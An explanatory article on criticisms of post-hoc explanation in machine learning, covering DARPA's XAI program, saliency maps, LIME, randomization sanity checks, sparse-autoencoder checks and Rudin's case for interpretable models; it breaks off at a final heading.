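# Criticisms of post-hoc explanation in the era of DARPA's Explainable AI program

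## DARPA's program and what counts as a post-hoc explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning concerned with making the outputs of trained models understandable to people. These models are hard to understand because people don't write their rules. Instead, a training procedure adjusts numerical weights, often millions of them in a neural network, until the outputs fit a set of examples. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the model labeled one photograph "wolf" and another "husky". A model is called a black box if people cannot follow it, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

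One remedy is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that people can follow its computation. The other is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its outputs after training. Most criticism of post-hoc explanation concerns faithfulness, also called fidelity, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Faithfulness can be very low even when an explanation is clear and persuasive.

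Criticism of post-hoc explanation developed alongside the Explainable AI program at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, and critics often direct it at that program. Whether the criticism applies depends on what the program's teams built.

### Aims, dates and teams

According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA conceived the program in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021. David Gunning, a DARPA program manager, created the program and ran it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over.

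The program was for end users, who depend on a system they did not build. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives two examples. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data, and must decide which to pursue and which are false alarms. An operator of an autonomous system, such as a drone, must decide how to use it on future missions. At a meeting for bidders the day after the call came out, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions such a user would ask, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, and when to trust it. The stated goal was for users to "appropriately trust" these systems. By that standard, an explanation that raised a user's confidence in a bad recommendation would be a failure.

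Research began in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven developer teams and a twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that studied the psychology of explanation. Five of the developer teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator and relied mainly on user studies.

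### Three strategies

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, and it offered bidders three strategies for easing that tension.

"Deep explanation" meant changing deep learning (neural networks with many layers) so that a network learns features people can name or comes with a generator of explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), illustrated this with a bird classifier that outputs the explanation that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown.

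DARPA used "interpretable models" to mean models that are learned in a more structured form from the start. One of its examples was Bayesian Rule Lists, a method for learning compact models made of rules. Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the method, later became a leading critic of explaining black boxes.

"Model induction" meant experimenting on any finished model from the outside to infer an approximate model that people can understand. This simple approximation, called a surrogate model, imitates the black box and serves as its explanation. DARPA's example was LIME, described below. The agency also suggested that richer techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, but such explanations could be plausible without being faithful to that reasoning.

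Model induction is post-hoc by construction, unlike the interpretable models. Deep explanation may or may not be post-hoc, depending on whether the explanation comes from the network's own structure or from something added later.

### From gradient to saliency map

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input said to matter most for the model's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made theirs from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. They started from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, so that the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

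$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$, and $w$ holds one number for each pixel value. The recipe is then short:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score for the class of interest, before the step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel value. (Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to adjust weights.)
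3. Drop the signs and, for a color image, keep the largest of each pixel's three values.
4. Lay the numbers out as a picture, bright where they are large.

Computing the map takes a single backward pass and no extra labels. The map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is not quite the same as how much each pixel contributes to it. Even in a linear model, a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the score, yet the map shows it as bright if its weight is large.

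The early evidence for these maps was that they tend to fall on objects. Simonyan's group used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for a winner with fuller supervision. This is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, but a map that locates the dog in a picture doesn't necessarily show what the network used to classify it as a dog.

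*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient deeper inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the paper's main examples, which the method enlarges to the size of the photograph.

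They also tried to measure faithfulness. They masked patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the heat map. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the masking results was 0.254, while those of the earlier methods they tested ranged from 0.168 to 0.220. Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods by this test, but still not very faithful, since perfect agreement would be 1.

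### How LIME fits a simple model to a black box

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one prediction at a time. For a photograph it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels. (For a text, the units are words.)
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches grayed out.
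3. Feed every copy to the black box and record the answers.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the black box's answers from which patches are present, using only a handful of patches.

The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

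where $f$ is the black box, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces its answers near the input $x$, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity.

Ribeiro's group conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and Selvaraju's group made the same point about heat maps. Ribeiro's group therefore designed LIME only for local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches the model's behavior near one input. Two models can also produce the same outputs through different computations, so matching outputs do not show that an explanation computes them as the model does.

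Ribeiro and his coauthors tested LIME on small decision trees and sparse linear classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But these models can be understood without LIME, and the same check can't be done on a large neural network, where the right answer isn't known. Ribeiro and his coauthors also acknowledged that no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

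### Did DARPA's program pay for LIME and Grad-CAM?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the program funded both. This cannot be true of LIME, because its paper appeared in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call for proposals, which cited it as existing work. The paper's acknowledgements credit the Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a research center in a different program that DARPA co-sponsored, so some DARPA money may have reached LIME through that program.

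Grad-CAM's connection to the program is more complicated. The paper came out in October 2016, seven months before the program's research began, so the program did not fund the invention. But Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, then worked on the team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, and Gunning listed Grad-CAM among that team's techniques in 2017. Criticism of Grad-CAM therefore bears on the program's own work, whereas LIME was a method that DARPA presented to bidders as a promising example.

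### Which teams did post-hoc work

The 2019 table of teams in Gunning and Aha does not divide them into post-hoc and otherwise, but the descriptions mostly settle the matter.

Several teams in DARPA's program produced post-hoc explanations. Texas A&M used "mimic learning", in which a deep model makes the predictions and a shallow model explains them, with heat maps to show the predictive features. Raytheon BBN named individual neurons and highlighted the regions of an image that most influenced the answer. Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts, observed the effect on the trained model, and built a causal model of the results. Rutgers selected the few examples that best conveyed a model's inference. Berkeley also did some post-hoc work, training additional networks to write justifications.

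The University of Texas at Dallas instead used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, in which the explanation comes from the same structure that produces the answer. UCLA's and-or graphs, which represent a scene or a task as a composition of parts, belong in the same category, but they relied on features from deep networks, so the bottom layer stayed opaque.

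Several teams worked on both post-hoc explanation and models that are interpretable by design. Berkeley also built networks from explicit modules, whose structure people can inspect. Carnegie Mellon worked on inherently explainable policies for systems that learn by trial and error, and separately on ways to explain existing black-box policies. Oregon State let programmers write an agent as a program with marked choice points, used neural networks to make the choices, and then trained another network to explain each choice. SRI International and the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) combined built-in structure with added visualizations, so their work is harder to classify.

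Most of the work in DARPA's program was post-hoc, but DARPA had also asked for inherently interpretable models in its call. Two of the eleven teams put such models at the center of their work, and others used them in part of theirs. Afroogh and colleagues say that these designs became something of an afterthought under the initiative, which is too strong for the program itself.

### Lipton on what "interpretability" means

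Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made a more basic criticism of both kinds of work. Researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word, and when they gave reasons for wanting interpretability, the reasons differed. Lipton found that these reasons had one thing in common: people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data doesn't capture something they care about.

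People who ask for interpretability often say they want trust. If trust means confidence that the model is accurate, then accuracy figures supply it and interpretability adds nothing. It might instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or knowing which cases it gets wrong. Other researchers want hints about causes, although a model trained to predict learns only associations. Others worry about what happens when conditions change. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because such patients received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have taken that treatment away. Some users want more information than a bare prediction, such as similar past cases. People subject to decisions about bail or credit want grounds to contest them. An explanation can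 serve one of these aims and be useless for another. Similar cases, for example, might help a doctor but give a defendant nothing to dispute. DARPA's goal that users should understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their systems combines several of these aims.

Lipton then divided methods into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and it has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge to a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation extracts further information from a trained model, often without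 showing how the model works. Its forms include written justifications, visualizations, local explanations such as saliency maps and LIME, and comparisons with similar examples.

By these definitions, linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks, despite the common claim that they are. Linear models do have greater algorithmic transparency. But nobody can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than either. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can switch from negative to positive depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

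Lipton was wary of post-hoc explanation. A saliency map is local, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. His larger worry was that developers who optimize explanations for what users like to hear may end up, deliberately or not, with ones that are plausible but misleading, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to cover discrimination. His example from machine learning was a system that trained a second model to reproduce the explanations human players had given of their own strategy. The second model's sentences may sound right without describing the agent's decisions. The same doubt applies to the woodpecker caption, because a network that has learned how people describe woodpeckers can mention the red crown whether or not the classifier used it.

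Yet Lipton saw value in post-hoc explanation, which can tell people useful things about a model without exposing its mechanism or reducing its accuracy. It is also the only kind of interpretability that humans have, since people may well make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Lipton asked anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it.

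Some of the early work passes that test. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses and saw that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They rebalanced the training photographs, which raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 82% to 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 subjects trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and the subjects were graduate students trained in machine learning, unlike the analysts and drone operators DARPA had in mind.

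## Tests of whether saliency maps depend on the model

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a large network looks like, so people have often judged the maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require a correct map. The tester destroys what the network has learned, draws the map again, and checks whether it has changed. A map that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned, and is an example of the plausible but misleading explanation that Lipton warned about.

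### The methods they tested

Most of the methods start from the gradient. Write $S(x)$ for the network's score for one class on the input $x$, and $\odot$ for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The plain gradient map and its simplest variant, gradient times input, are

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}, \qquad E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

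Multiplying by the input stops pixels whose value is zero from lighting up, as they can in a plain gradient map.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation, where a feature matters but the score is already so high that small changes to the feature no longer move it. The method starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, typically all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

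$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S(z_t)\, dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$$

Here $\nabla S(z_t)$ is the gradient of the score at $z_t$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the image.

Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

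Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass backward through the ReLU units between a network's layers. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at every unit that ReLU set to zero for the image. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. The resulting maps look cleaner than raw gradients, but the method can't show evidence against a class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heat map to get finer detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

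### Scrambling the weights

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others unchanged. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a plain network without convolutions) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. A fourth network, Inception v4, estimated children's ages from bone X-rays.

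They compared the maps before and after in four ways. Two were rank correlations of the pixel values, one with signs kept and one with signs dropped. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. A gradient map compared with random noise scores almost exactly zero on all four.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. In the most striking example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map for the trained X-ray network as for a version with completely random weights.

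In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the signs, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, had become meaningless even though the maps still looked right.

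A model with two inputs is enough to reproduce this. Let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and take the input $(5, 0)$:

| | Learned weights (2, 3) | Scrambled weights (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | −5 |
| Gradient | (2, 3) | (−1, 4) |
| Gradient times input | (10, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped, largest value scaled to 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The gradient has changed completely and the output has changed sign, but the last row, which is what a viewer would see, is identical. (With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as gradient times input for any linear model. The 2018 paper's derivation has a stray factor of one half, which scaling removes.) The same thing happens on a larger scale with MNIST. Its background pixels are zero, so the digit shows up whatever the weights are.

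The unchanged map is correct in one respect, because the second input contributes nothing under either set of weights. The error comes from dropping the signs and then treating the shape of the input as a finding about the network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which Integrated Gradients passed once the signs were kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent catalog of methods, lists both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing.

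### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues changed the training data instead of the weights. They randomly shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. If a saliency map explains how images relate to their true labels, it should look very different for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on the true ones.

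The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many values changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of a working classifier.

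### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training and no model, so it can't explain a classification. Yet its output for a photograph closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. They analyzed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter followed by ReLU, whose output is the sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighboring units are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge stands out in the map even if the filter is random. They suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks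 but did not prove it. They also cited earlier theoretical work that found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

A person who knows that a picture contains a bird sees the bird's outline in a saliency map and assumes the network relied on it. The early evidence for saliency maps, that they tend to highlight objects, is therefore weak on its own.

### What the result meant for the DARPA program

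Grad-CAM, the method on the Raytheon BBN team's list, passed the tests in the 2018 paper, so the paper's best-known failures don't apply to it. Guided Grad-CAM failed, but that would count against the team's work only if the team used that version.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its structural similarity scores were among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed, so by this measure its maps barely changed. This may be because blurry heat maps tend to look alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* marks the evidence for the Grad-CAM family as partial because its variants differ. It lists no randomization results for LIME. LIME's explanations almost certainly depend on the model, since they are fitted to its outputs, but they can be unfaithful in other ways.

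### Why passing is not enough

A method that ignored the network and output new random noise every time would pass the test, because no two of its maps would look alike. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for structural similarity, showing that unrelated maps get the lowest expected score as long as the maps aren't negatively correlated. They added that gradients in ReLU networks are statistically much like noise. The plain gradient may therefore have done well partly because it is noisy, and the test can't show how much of its result comes from noise and how much from real sensitivity to the weights.

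They also compared the ranking with that of an occlusion test, which replaces patches of the image with a blurred copy and checks whether the network's output changes most where the map is bright. By this test, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, was clearly more faithful than the gradient, which had passed. It also clearly beat gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

Part of their explanation is that a faithful map should sometimes change little when weights are randomized. If the lower layers $\phi$ keep their trained weights and the upper layers $g$ are randomized, the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, $g$ can't respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both before and after randomization. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change when only the top layers are random.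 It is a weaker defense of Guided Backpropagation on the bone X-ray, where every layer was random, leaving no trained $\phi$.

### Does the outcome depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so random and trained networks both respond to it. Correct maps for the two networks could therefore look the same, and this would not be evidence against the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centered object, may have the same problem.

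So they designed tasks in which a trained network must rely on a particular part of the image that a random network would not favor. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained networks highlighted the relevant object, while those of the random networks did not. The plain gradient did equally well, so this version of the test does not show that either method is better.

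The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it is enough to refute the broadest reading of the 2018 result, that Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on the model. It does not refute the narrower result that, for an ordinary photograph of one object, the kind of image users mostly have, the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

A method's score also depends on the type of network it is applied to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scrambled three networks that locate objects in photographs and scored by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 images. All four methods they tried scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With the older Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. Guided Backpropagation scored the same as the other methods with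 EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLU units, so the method reduces to the plain gradient.

### Repairs to the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes. One version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other, Efficient MPRT, stops comparing maps for likeness and asks instead whether the map becomes more complex when the network is fully random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to classifiers of remote-sensing images, gives the formula as

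$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

where $\Phi$ is the map, $f$ the trained network, $f_R$ the random one, and $\xi$ a measure of complexity. A method that prints noise for both networks now scores about zero instead of winning. The price is a new assumption, that a trained network's map ought to be simpler than a random network's.

Researchers also still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new saliency method as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the objections of Binder's group.

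### Can explanations expose a cue nobody suspects?

Sensitivity to the model's weights is only a minimal requirement for a saliency map. People often want explanations in order to catch a model that gets the right answers for a bad reason, like the classifier that recognized wolves by snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the cue to a clean image of another class switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

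They then measured the structural similarity between pairs of maps. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate age:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: spurious model's map and the tag itself | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
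| Clean images: spurious model's map and normal model's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tagged images: normal model's map and the tag itself | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row is encouraging. If someone already suspects the tag and gives the model tagged images, the maps highlight it, and Guided Backpropagation does so best. The third row undermines much of this result, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it, so a doctor who saw the tag highlighted couldn't tell a defective model from a sound one.

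The second row covers the case where nobody suspects the tag and all the images are clean. Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps for both models, so it would not alert a user to the problem. The other three methods produced maps that were only weakly similar, but a user would not have a normal model for comparison, and a difference between the maps would not identify the hospital tag as the cause. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

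In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, scores from TCAV (a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names), or no explanation. When the researchers had not told participants about possible spurious cues, the median rating for models that relied on such cues was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made participants more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, only those with TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

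Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple synthetic images. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not seen. From heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore carry traces of the defect. But the classifier was trained on examples from models with the same defect, which someone looking for an unknown cue would not have.

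### The same control on language models

Since 2023, much work on explaining language models has relied on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, corresponds to a concept. Because there are too many latents to inspect by hand, another language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description of it. The latent's score measures how well that description predicts where it is active.

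Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the 2018 control on this procedure. They took the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on four versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
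- a model that kept its trained word codes but had random weights elsewhere
- the model as it stood before training began

A fifth version, meant to fail, was the trained model with a new random code for each occurrence of a word. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write and test the descriptions.

The description procedure is supposed to reveal what a model has learned. In the largest model, however, the score curves for the trained version overlapped with those for random versions that had learned nothing, while the version meant to fail stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

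The latents suggest that this happens because a random network still gives the same word a similar internal code each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word. One latent from an untrained model was active on "trainers", another on "papers". Such latents are easy to describe and get high scores. Heap's group therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words. The spread grew in deeper layers of the trained model, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, but not in the random models.

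Unlike Guided Backpropagation, which produced the same map for both networks, the autoencoders found different latents, but the average score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders capture only what a random model would yield. They tested only one family of models and one main collection of text.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behavior. The researchers also built artificial data with known true features, some far more common than others. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in that data, but three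 found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%.

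## Rudin's case for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) objects to the whole practice of building a black box and then explaining it. The objection therefore applies even if a saliency method that fails a randomization test is replaced with a better one. The argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, and about troubleshooting models. For these purposes, Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models, whose explanation is the computation itself.

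### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" narrowly, to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behavior. If the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box. So a separate explanation must misrepresent the black box for some inputs. People who can't tell whether their own explanation is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

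If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the two disagree on 100 of 1,000 decisions. Anyone who can run both models can find those 100 cases and discard the explanations. Faulty explanations are harder to find among the other 900, because the surrogate may reach the same answer for a reason the black box never used.

Rudin illustrates this with models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both, a surrogate could match their predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose the black box predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offenses, and the surrogate predicts arrest for everyone in group A:

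| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Black box predicts arrest | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Surrogate predicts arrest | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Both make the same prediction | 450 | 450 | 900 |

The surrogate's predictions match the black box's 90% of the time, but its explanation is wrong in all 1,000 cases because the black box doesn't use group membership.

Rudin suspects that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. Outsiders can't settle the question because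 the formula is secret. ProPublica's model may still correctly describe how scores differ between groups, which matters to defendants whatever the formula contains.

### Explanations that leave out too much

An accurate explanation can also leave out too much. A saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the problem. One photograph can't show how often maps for different labels look alike, but Rudin expects it to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. The 2018 comparison with an edge detector supports that tendency for Guided Backpropagation in particular.

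Two further objections are practical. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to adjust the score for it, and it is hard to know by how much without knowing how the score was calculated. COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors. If people enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) will have at least one error. But this second objection is to the length of the form, which publishing the formula would not change.

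### Explanations that answer one question

The claim that explanations must be wrong is nearly true by definition for a surrogate for the whole model, but it doesn't follow for an explanation that answers a single question. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks whether $1,000 less debt would have changed the result. The bank can change that one entry, rerun the model and report the answer, which will be exactly true even though it reveals almost nothing else about the model.

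Rudin argues that such counterfactual explanations are not enough for high-stakes decisions, though she doesn't call them false. One reason is that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. Another is that these explanations don't help anyone combine the model's output with outside information.

She also accepts that many so-called explanations are useful as "summaries of predictions", and asks researchers to call them that. Her own group produces such summaries. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of telling a rejected applicant that the model had predicted default for all 594 other past applicants with an average of less than 48 months in their credit files. The statement is true of every case it covers, and the algorithm that finds such statements works on any model.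 Part of the dispute is therefore about what should be called an "explanation".

Rudin grants that post-hoc explanation can help with troubleshooting. A network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, and she writes that even an explained black box would have exposed this. The 2022 experiments with hospital tags give less reason for confidence, because the maps also highlighted tags that the model didn't use.

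In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue that Rudin's worry about faithfulness may hold for methods that use only inputs and outputs, but that she neglects methods that use the model's internals. As evidence they cite the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 randomization tests. This is weak evidence, because random noise would pass too. They argue more convincingly that an explanation need not be complete to be useful. Identifying one faulty cue can be enough to reject a model, and in a complete account that cue might be lost in the detail.

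### What feature attributions can't tell a user

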